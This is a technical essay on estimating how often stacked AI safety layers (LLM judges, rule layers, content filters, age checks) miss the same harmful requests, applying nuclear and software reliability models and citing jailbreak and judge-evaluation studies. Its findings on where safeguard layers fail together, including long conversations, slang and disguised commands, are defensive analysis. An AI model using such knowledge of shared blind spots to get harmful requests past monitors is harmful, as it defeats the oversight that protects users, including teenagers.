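Yang checked each pair of layers with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an overlap at least as extreme as the observed one if the layers were independent. After a correction for testing ten pairs, all six pairs of judges showed a significant correlation, and none of the four pairs with the rule layer did. The rule layer may still be correlated with the judges, because a test based on about eight expected joint misses can fail to detect a moderate correlation. With a smaller test set, every pair would have looked independent.

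Showing independence requires an equivalence test, in which the analyst decides in advance how much dependence would be negligible and then tries to rule out any more than that. Yang measured dependence with the odds ratio, ad ÷ bc in the notation of the two-by-two table, which is 1 under independence. The odds ratio was 15.2 for Haiku and Opus and 0.86 for the rule layer and Opus. Yang's main criterion was that the 90% interval for the odds ratio lie entirely between 0.5 and 2.

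| Rule layer paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

No pair passed the test for independence. Three of the four had too few joint misses to pass even if their odds ratio had been exactly 1. The pair with Sonnet had enough data, but the interval for its odds ratio extended below 0.5, so the two layers may share noticeably fewer misses than independent layers would. That would be good for a safeguard stack, but it would still mean the layers aren't independent. When reviews were counted as misses, this pair passed on its own but failed after a correction for testing four pairs.

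Yang had also required φ to lie between −0.30 and 0.30. All four rule pairs met this criterion, but so did two judges, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was about 8.5. Because their solo miss rates were 1.4% and 17%, their φ could not exceed 0.27, so they would have met the criterion even if Sonnet had missed every action that GPT-5.5 missed. Yang had included the pairs of judges as a check and had written beforehand that a criterion they could meet would not count as evidence of independence.

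Yang set the criteria after analysing an earlier round of verdicts, so the test was not blind. Yang kept the main criterion even though one of the odds ratios already known, 2.19, lay outside it. Yang detected no correlation but did not establish independence.

An operator can still use these results by calculating with the unfavourable end of the interval. For the rule layer and Haiku, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean a joint miss rate of about 2.6%, compared with 1.4% under independence. Wrongly assuming independence would therefore understate the rate by a factor of nearly two, which may be tolerable for some harms. A larger test would narrow the interval. By a standard approximation, if the rule layer and Opus really are independent, they would have an 80% chance of meeting Yang's main criterion in a test of around 1,600 actions of the same kind. That estimate does not include any correction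 for testing several pairs.

### Conservative claims from partial knowledge

An operator may need an estimate before anyone can run thousands of paired tests. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems have the same problem. Researchers have worked out what these engineers can claim if they state what they believe and assume the worst about the rest.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, begin with an argument they heard from engineers licensing a system with two channels, either of which could make the plant safe. The engineers had multiplied the channels' failure rates, believing those rates to be pessimistic enough to outweigh any modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubted that one could trade these things off informally. They ask the assessor for one number instead, the probability d that the channels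 are worse than independent. In the worst case, being worse than independent means complete coupling. If p₁ is the smaller failure rate, then

joint failure rate ≤ (1 − d) × p₁p₂ + d × p₁

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor has a 10% doubt that they fail independently. The upper limit on the joint failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the product of the two rates, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. If the system then handles 2,000 demands without failing, the limit falls to about 2 in 100,000 and the doubt to under 4%. If the channels always failed together, the system would have had only a 14% chance of handling those demands without failing. These limits are averages over what the assessor believes, so they can't be compared directly with a 95% limit from the rule of three.

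The result is very sensitive to the initial doubt. For channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, an assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 clean demands to claim a joint rate of one in a million. With a 1% doubt, 1,055 are enough, about a fortieth as many. Few people could justify choosing one of these doubts over the other. For two language models acting as judges, Yang's results make even a 10% doubt look far too low.

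A different approach works when one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, took the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was perfect, but the backup was simple and hard-wired. Littlewood and Rushby show that

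joint failure rate ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B has any fault)

Here A is the complex channel and B is the simple one. Multiplication is valid in this case because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the current demand. A hard demand may make A fail, but it doesn't make B any more likely to contain a fault. To be safe, Littlewood and Rushby assume that if B does have a fault, it fails whenever A fails.

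Assessors' beliefs about the two channels can still be linked. For example, if A fails because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability of failure from causes common to both channels. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is then about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C.

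A sharing control that keeps every new picture private, whatever the user's age, might qualify as B, but a neural-network content filter cannot, because everyone knows it sometimes misses. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, the operator is 99% sure that the control has no fault, and shared causes add 0.1%. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.1% + 5% × 1%, or 0.15%. That figure depends on the operator's belief about the control. If the control does have a fault, up to 5% of harmful requests could end in a visible picture. If the control applied only to accounts identified as minors', the operator would already know that it fails whenever the age gate does and could not claim it was perfect.

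Sometimes an assessor can give only a confidence level for each number. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the method to such cases, and Littlewood and Rushby sum up the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands and 90% confident that B's chance of having a fault is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be at least 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, even if the two doubts are related. The rule combines A's failure rate with B's chance of having any fault, so it doesn't justify multiplying the miss rates of two ordinary filters.

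In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) derive non-Bayesian limits on joint failure from how much the difficulty of cases varies. They define a case's difficulty as the probability that a program developed in a given way would fail on it. If two such programs are linked only through difficulty, the second's probability of failing when the first has failed is at most the failure rate on the hardest case. The pair's average joint failure rate is therefore at most that rate multiplied by the failure rate of one program alone. For two filters that each miss 5% of requests overall and no more than 30% of the hardest kind, the limit would be 1.5%, compared with 0.25% if they failed independently.

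If the assessor knows only that the hardest case is k times as difficult as the easiest, the joint rate is at most (k + 1)² ÷ (4k) times the square of the solo rate, as long as the solo rate is not very high. For a simple programming problem with about 3,000 submitted solutions, k was 2.25, so the joint rate could exceed the square of the solo rate by at most 17%. For an industrial safety system with an assumed solo rate of 1 in 100, Bishop and Strigini estimated k at 5.7. Their table gives a limit of 2.6 in 10,000, but their formula gives 2.0 in 10,000, which is twice the square of the solo rate. These limits apply to the average over the pairs of programs that a development process might produce, so a particular pair can exceed them.

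For AI filters, the limit based on k is rarely useful, because a filter may never miss the most blatant requests, which leaves k with no upper bound. The other limit requires only the miss rate for the hardest kind of request, which testers can measure directly if they have identified that kind correctly.

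## Finding out why layers miss the same cases

Two filters may miss the same requests because they share something, such as a base model, or because some requests are hard for any filter to recognise. These causes need different remedies but can produce the same number of joint misses. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people each write a version of the same program.

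### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. Its supporters expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

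The average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs, and six versions never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students' university doesn't explain the overlap, since version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed.

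Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But a shared mistake doesn't always make versions fail together this often. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

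Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch one person's odd mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so the common ones remain. They doubted that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

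### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. They called the experiment a class project with casual development and too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

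In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could tell whether those programs failed independently. NASA had led a study of 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed them, which included Kelly, also rejected the idea that the programs failed independently.

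Knight and Leveson seem to have been right to reject the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently. Their critics may still be right that more disciplined development would reduce the correlation between failures, but neither side had run a controlled comparison to test this. Knight and Leveson claimed only that a calculation assuming independence may overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless.

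### How difficulty alone makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program for the same task. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the share of those programs that would fail on x. Choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that users supply. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

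joint rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The mean difficulty is the failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the result of multiplying the two programs' failure rates. The second term is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. On average, two programs drawn from one population therefore fail together at least as often as independent programs would, and more often if difficulty varies at all.

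Suppose two filters each miss 1% of easy requests and half of hard ones, and nothing else links them.

| Requests | Share | One filter misses | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

The joint miss rate is 2.5%, seven times the 0.35% that multiplying the solo rates gives. Because 85% of the requests that the first filter misses are hard, the second filter misses 43% of the requests that reach it. The correlation between the two filters' misses is 0.39, close to the 0.43 that Yang measured for two language models acting as judges. A correlation of that size therefore doesn't prove that two layers share a component. A third filter of the same kind would only halve the joint rate, to 1.25%, because almost all the requests that reach it are hard.

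The formula is hard to use. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that everything depends on the variance term, which is difficult to estimate, and treats the model as essentially conceptual. Whether a case counts as difficult also depends on the group being compared. A message in new slang may be hard for every language model on the market but easy for a fifteen-year-old. It counts as a difficult case if the group contains only language models, but looks more like a weakness the models share if the group includes teenagers.

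### Layers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the same idea for a model that writes code and another that checks it. In both cases, the variance becomes a covariance:

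joint rate = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

Suppose filter A misses half of all harmful requests in slang, and filter B misses half of those that come late in a long conversation. Each kind makes up 10% of harmful requests, the two don't overlap, and each filter misses 1% of everything else. Each filter still misses 5.9% of harmful requests on its own, but both miss the same request only 0.11% of the time. That joint miss rate would be 0.35% if the filters were independent, and 2.5% if both missed half of the same kind of request.

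Giving layers opposite weaknesses takes some effort. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes several ways to try. Developers can let teams work freely and hope they make different mistakes, or impose different tools and methods on them. They can also give each subsystem different inputs and a different principle of operation. Aircraft, for example, carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. But keeping teams apart has a drawback. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements.

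### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages or coding tools did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs that could be compared across languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different coding tools.

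Most of the faulty programs got the same geometry wrong. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs should have found the smallest circle containing the points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Ron and colleagues trace many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle problem seems hard rather than ambiguous, since the ambiguity they describe is about how to compare angles. But the models may also have learned the same shortcut from the same published code. The experiment can't separate these explanations, although students in the 1980s, who had no training data in common, also had trouble with the geometry.

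Combining programs in groups of three that decided by majority vote still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three. Voting removed the failures unique to one program but left most of the shared ones.

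### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Operators often hope to avoid correlated misses by buying filters from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' errors are. It used the answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, the answers of a second set of 71 models to about 14,000, and 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs. When two models in the set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the set of 349, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

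Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set of models and 2.2 in the smaller. On the résumés, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy had a larger effect. In the set of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. An operator who replaces two mediocre filters with the two best on the market may therefore get lower solo miss rates but less diversity.

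These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so they are not conditional miss rates. A filter that allows a harmful request has only one way to be wrong. Some questions probably also have one tempting wrong answer, which would make models agree even if they had nothing in common. That would not as easily explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

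The evidence on actual safeguards is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. In Yang's tests, pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge were equivalent to 1.40 to 1.57 independent layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Counting requests for human review as misses about halved this gap, and Yang had no record of which version of GPT-5.5 had given the verdicts. Pairs that included a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, for which Yang had proper records, were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.43 layers, depending on the pair and how Yang counted review requests. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing vendors where the records are sound.

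Ghanem suggests that layers from different vendors can miss the same cases because separate companies may still train their models on the same public text and code. Using a different vendor therefore removes only some of what the layers share. He expects fixed rules, automatic code analysers and formal proofs to restore independence for the faults they cover, because they differ in kind from language models. This fits Yang's finding that the rule layer's misses were nearly uncorrelated with the judges'. Ghanem calls his larger claim, that AI systems used to build, defend and test software fail together, a hypothesis.

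Shared mistakes can also hide joint misses from evaluators. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a grading model makes the same mistakes as the filters, it will label some of their joint misses harmless, and the stack will look safer than it is.

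### How much of the correlation is difficulty?

Two of the studies of AI safeguards tried to put a number on it. For their jailbreak tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a random-intercept model, which gives each safeguard one number for its strength and each harmful behaviour one number for its difficulty:

log-odds of a successful attack = number for the safeguard + number for the behaviour

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the attack's chance of success. Nothing else links the safeguards in this model. The model predicted an average correlation of 0.487 between pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, excluding the guard model. The observed average was 0.585. By this estimate, difficulty accounts for 83% of the association.

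Their other method measured difficulty by the attack's success rate against the unprotected model and held it constant. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. The percentages changed much more when the researchers changed the test. By the same method, difficulty accounted for only 48% of the correlation when a different adversary attacked Vicuna, and 34% on Llama-2.

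Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all protected the same model, but found that they could explain the data without assuming this. The data don't rule it out, though, because the researchers measured difficulty by how easily that same model failed without safeguards. Some of the measured difficulty could therefore reflect a mechanism the safeguards share through the model. Settling this would take an experiment that changes the underlying model and keeps the safeguards the same, which they did not run.

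Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, leaving out the two judges being compared. When the ratings used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess joint misses, or 61.8% if a request for human review counted as a miss. When Yang added the rule layer, the shares fell to 31.8% and 48.1%, even though the judges' verdicts were the same. The rule layer's misses do little to predict which actions are hard for a language model, so including them made the ratings less precise.

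Measuring difficulty only with language models has the opposite fault. If all the models misread an action because of something in their common training data, the action looks difficult, and the calculation attributes the effect of the shared data to difficulty. Yang concludes that the share explained by difficulty cannot be determined precisely, and that the unexplained remainder does not prove a shared mechanism.

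Yang also tested whether judges fail together because disguised commands fool them. If so, joint misses should be more common among actions that use encoding or similar tricks, but they were less common. The narrower version of this test had at most three joint misses among the disguised actions for any pair of judges, so it can rule out only a strong effect. It also doesn't address mechanisms that leave no trace in the text.

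### Separating the explanations in a product

An analyst can begin by sorting test cases by difficulty, using a rating that doesn't come from either layer. The rating can come from people or from properties such as language and topic. Suppose 100 harmful requests are rated hard, and two filters each miss 50 of them. If difficulty is the only thing linking their misses, about 25 of these requests should get past both filters. If 40 do, something else has to explain the extra 15. The filters may share a component, or some of the "hard" requests may be much harder than the rest.

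To find out why filters miss the same requests, the analyst has to change something the filters share. If they share a base model, the developers can rebuild one on a different model, keep its overall miss rate about the same, and run the same requests again. A drop from 40 joint misses to about 25 would be good evidence that the shared base model was responsible.

Changing the cases can also help show why layers miss them. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made the 1986 programs fail. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again 0% to 99% of the time. Testers can likewise reword a missed request without changing what it asks for. If both filters then block it, they missed the original because of its wording rather than its subject.

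If the layers miss the same cases because those cases are hard, adding another filter that reads the same text in much the same way will help little, even if it comes from a different vendor. The operator needs a layer that uses different information, a way to make the cases easier, or a person to decide them. If the layers share a faulty component, replacing it in one of them may be enough. Three familiar problems in products for teenagers show that the same kind of miss can have either cause.

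Suppose a teenager uses a new code word for a drug and both filters let the request through. If the word also has an innocent meaning and the message gives no clue to which one the teenager intends, even a well-informed person couldn't be sure. A second filter that reads only that message couldn't tell either, but one that can see the earlier conversation might. If other teenagers understand the word at once, the filters probably missed it because their training data is old. Testers can check this by replacing the code word with the drug's ordinary name. If both filters then block the request, the developers can add recent slang to one filter's training data and see whether the two filters miss the same requests less often.

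Face scans from two different companies may both take an older-looking sixteen-year-old for an adult. If people shown the same photographs make the same mistake, the face probably doesn't contain enough information to judge age, and a third face scan would help little. An identity document or the way an account is used provides different information and could catch teenagers the scans miss. But a teenager who looks older may also write like an adult, so the operator still has to measure the joint miss rate. If people guess the ages correctly and the scans are wrong mainly for one ethnic group, the cause is more likely to be gaps in the training photographs, and better training photographs could help.

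**Long conversations.** Grok's companion Good Rudi became less safe as conversations went on. In another product, two filters might block a request at the start of a chat but both miss it after sixty messages. Both may read only the last few messages, a shared design decision that the operator can change for one of them. The testers can then give that filter the whole conversation and repeat the test. If it still misses the request, long conversations may be hard for this kind of filter however much it reads, and starting a new chat after a certain length could help more than adding another filter.

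## Applying common-cause failure models from reliability engineering

An operator who has run every layer on the same cases can count the joint misses. Often, though, the operator has only each layer's own miss rate and some record of how often misses coincide, perhaps from an older version or another product. Nuclear engineers have long worked with this kind of evidence, because two emergency pumps rarely fail together at any one plant. They take a ratio from records pooled across plants, such as the share of pump failures that affect both pumps, and multiply it by the pump failure rate at the plant they are studying.

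Such ratios cover only the dependencies that the diagram leaves out. An age gate that switches off other layers stays in the diagram, so the ratios apply to layers on the same side of the gate, such as two filters that read the same request.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, written β, dates from 1975 and is still the most widely used of these ratios. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that defeats the whole group at once. If each of two layers misses a share Q of cases, βQ is the part they have in common and (1 − β)Q is the part each has to itself. Both layers miss if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to miss separately:

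joint miss rate = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If each layer misses 1% of cases (Q) and 10% of those misses are shared (β), both layers miss 0.1% of cases through shared failures and another 0.0081% through independent failures that coincide. The pair therefore misses 0.108% of cases, about eleven times the 0.01% that two fully independent layers would miss.

The formula can also be used to estimate β from observed miss rates. Two of Yang's AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and jointly missed 5.2%, which gives a β of about 0.46. In the model, this means that 46% of each judge's misses come from something that always defeats both, but a similar β can arise when some cases are simply harder for both judges. Suppose two filters are linked only by difficulty, and each misses half of the 10% of requests that are hard and 1% of the rest. Their joint miss rate is 2.5%, which gives a β of 0.40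 even though no shared cause exists. If only 1% of requests were hard, β would be 0.16. A fitted β therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the layers. This matters for AI safeguards because Alotaibi and Ahmed could attribute 71% of the correlation in one of their tests to difficulty.

Rausand points out in *Common Cause Failures* that this model assumes a shared cause defeats every component in the group. The assumption is harmless with two layers but can mislead with three. If a third filter of the same kind joins the two in the example, the model predicts a joint miss rate of 2.4%, which makes the new filter look almost useless, when it would actually halve the rate to 1.25%.

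Rausand's other criticism is that lowering β without also lowering Q raises the rate of independent failures, which people often forget to correct for. Suppose an operator removes half of the shared causes from the pair with a Q of 1% and a β of 10%. Each filter's own miss rate should fall to 0.95%. An analyst who changes β to 5% but leaves Q at 1% counts the removed misses as independent ones. The calculated joint miss rate is nearly right (0.059% instead of 0.058%), but each filter's own rate is too high. A variant called the C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones.

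### Alpha factors

Alpha factors allow for shared causes that defeat some components and spare others. The factor αₖ is the share of failure events that involve exactly k components:

αₖ = events in which exactly k components fail ÷ all failure events

A hypothetical log for three similar filters records 200 events in which a harmful request got past at least one filter. Only one filter missed the request in 150 events, two missed it in 35, and all three missed it in 15. Dividing each count by 200 gives factors of 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075.

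If each filter misses 5% of harmful requests, all three miss the same request about 0.85% of the time. The 200 events contain 150 + 70 + 45 = 265 misses, and 45 of these, or 17%, belong to triple events, so the rate is 17% of 5%. If the filters failed independently, it would be 0.0125%, nearly seventy times lower. Multiplying 5% by α₃ (0.075) would understate the rate, because α₃ counts each triple event once, although it contains three misses.

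Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the general formula for the probability that a particular set of k components out of m fails from a shared cause:

Qₖ = k ÷ C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ ÷ αₜ × Q

C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components. αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ and so on, which is 1.325 for this log. For all three filters failing together, the formula gives 3 ÷ 1 × 0.075 ÷ 1.325 × 5%, which is again 0.85%.

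A beta-factor model gives a much higher estimate from the same log. Of the 265 misses, 115 belong to events that involved more than one filter, so β is 0.43 and the predicted triple miss rate is 2.2%. The model treats every double miss as a triple miss. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to estimate β, which counts every shared event as two failures. That lowers β to 100 ÷ 250, or 0.40, but the predicted triple miss rate is still 2.0%.

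Alpha factors add nothing if the operator knows how many requests the filters judged. With three filters that each miss 5%, 265 misses imply about 1,767 requests, and 15 ÷ 1,767 is 0.85%. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, explain that engineers developed one family of these ratios to avoid needing the number of demands (here, requests). In their simulations of sparse data from different plants, plain counting did best whenever each kind of joint failure had occurred at least once. The ratios are useful when the number of requests is unknown, or when an analyst wants to apply the pattern of failures to filters with a different individual miss rate.

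### How the testers found the failures

The 0.85% figure assumes that every filter judged every request, which engineers call non-staggered testing. American nuclear plants instead use staggered testing for their emergency diesel generators, testing one at a time and checking the others only if the first one fails. A triple failure can then be found at any of three tests in a cycle, but a single failure at only one. The log will therefore contain more triple failures relative to single ones, even though the equipment is no worse.

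If the 200 events came from staggered tests, α₃ would be the chance that all three filters miss when the tested filter does. The triple miss rate would then be 0.075 × 5%, or 0.375%, less than half the earlier answer.

Using real records of diesel generators that failed to start, Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, shows that the estimated chance of both generators in a pair failing to start ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 in 100,000, depending on the assumed testing scheme and its matching formula. The industry's records of joint failures don't state the scheme, so the analyst has to choose one. Degonish compares this to Bertrand's paradox, where the answer to a question about a random line across a circle depends on how the line is drawn.

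AI teams can use either testing scheme without noticing. A team that runs all its filters in shadow mode on every request is doing non-staggered testing, while a team that audits filter A this week and runs B and C only on the requests that A missed is doing staggered testing.

### Greek letters and shocks

The multiple Greek letter model describes the same log with a chain of conditional probabilities. β is the chance that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component, and γ is the chance that a shared failure involves at least three components. Larger groups need additional parameters. In the invented log, β is 115 ÷ 265, or 0.434, and γ is 45 ÷ 115, or 0.391. Multiplying 5% by both gives 0.85%, as before.

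The binomial failure rate model starts from shocks that strike the group at a steady rate. Given a shock, each component fails with probability p, independently of the others, and components can also fail on their own. A hard request can play the part of a shock. The two filters that each miss half of the hard requests fit this model exactly, which is not true of the beta factor. (A faulty release is a shock of another kind, because it affects many users at once.)

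Under this model, a shock makes all three filters fail with probability p³ and exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p). The 15 triple and 35 double misses in the log therefore imply that p is about 0.56. Kelly and Hemphill show that the binomial, Greek letter and counting methods give the same estimates for three components, so the choice among them hardly matters for a three-filter stack.

The two models differ in their predictions for a fourth filter. With p at 0.56, the binomial model predicts that a fourth filter of the same kind would stop 44% of the triple misses, while the beta factor implies that it would stop practically none. Both could be wrong. Corwin Atwood, who developed the binomial model further in the 1980s, found that it underestimated how often all components failed together, so he added "lethal" shocks that defeat the whole group. A request in a language that none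 of the filters can process would be a lethal shock. If some of the 15 triple misses came from such shocks, the fourth filter would stop fewer than 44% of them.

In Kelly and Hemphill's simulations, the binomial estimates were best when joint failures were extremely rare, but could be too low when failures didn't follow the model's assumptions. The beta-factor estimates were too high, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. An operator can measure how much a fourth filter adds by running it on the cases that the other three missed.

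### Values from nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators still use this family of models. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts who assess reactor incidents, covers the alpha, beta, multiple Greek letter and causal alpha models.

In their 2026 review of the American data, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0107 for failures to start in a pair of motor-driven pumps, which means that about 11 in every 1,000 failure events disable both pumps. Of the 89 actions that at least one of Yang's two judges missed, both missed 29, so their α₂ is 29 ÷ 89, or 0.33, about thirty times the pumps' value.

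Causal alpha factors split the ratio by cause. For the same pumps, α₂ is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or heat. All three exceed the overall 0.0107 because that figure is an average weighted by how many failures each cause produces, and the remaining causes, mainly faults inside a single pump, pull it down. Regulators wanted these figures for judging real incidents. If a pump has failed because of a faulty procedure, the chance that the same procedure would have disabled the other pump is more relevant than an average over all causes. An AI operator who traces a miss to a shared policy document would want the same kind of figure.

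The data may not support such fine distinctions. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) notes that the database allows only one cause per event, usually the most immediate one. In one example, the immediate cause of a pump failure was humidity, but the humidity came from a steam leak and reached the electronics because maintenance staff had not sealed a cabinet. The coding is also inconsistent. One joint failure appears as a manufacturing error in the joint record and as wear in the record of one of its components.

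About a quarter of the causal entries have an error factor above 20, which usually means the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues would treat such values as undetermined. For now, Ma and colleagues also prefer ratios that distinguish component types rather than causes.

One of the clearest causal values, an α₂ of 0.219 for extreme environmental stress, may not belong in the data. It is about ten times the average, but Wishart and colleagues argue that a ratio shouldn't be applied to these failures because they aren't random and are set off by a particular event, such as debris flooding a water intake. Wishart and colleagues would put that event in the model and treat the failures as its consequences.

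The data are also becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year at US plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete common-cause failures, which disable every component in a group, fell from five a year to one every two years. The plants have presumably become safer, but Ma and colleagues expect analysts will need new methods to get meaningful estimates from so few events.

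### Choosing β from a checklist

Engineers designing a new system have no failures to count. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, offers them a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. The questions fall into eight groups:

- physical separation
- diversity and redundancy
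- complexity and experience with the design
- analysis and feedback from use
- procedures
- competence and training
- control of the environment
- environmental testing

The result is between 0.5% and 5% for signal-processing units, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the final action.

Hauge and colleagues criticise the checklist for responding too little to improvements. An engineer can separate two components better and still get the same β, because it usually takes several better answers to reach the next value in the table. They also suspect its 10% ceiling is too low for some equipment. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20% for seven groups of equipment. The industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%.

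Even these field values depend a good deal on judgement. Of 44 dangerous failures of fire dampers, 23 belonged to common-cause events, a raw share of 52%, but the proposed β is 20%. Hauge and colleagues consider raw shares too high because components that failed together did not always serve the same safety function. The installations also differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment. If β varies that much between platforms using similar valves, a single value seems unlikely to fit all AI filters.

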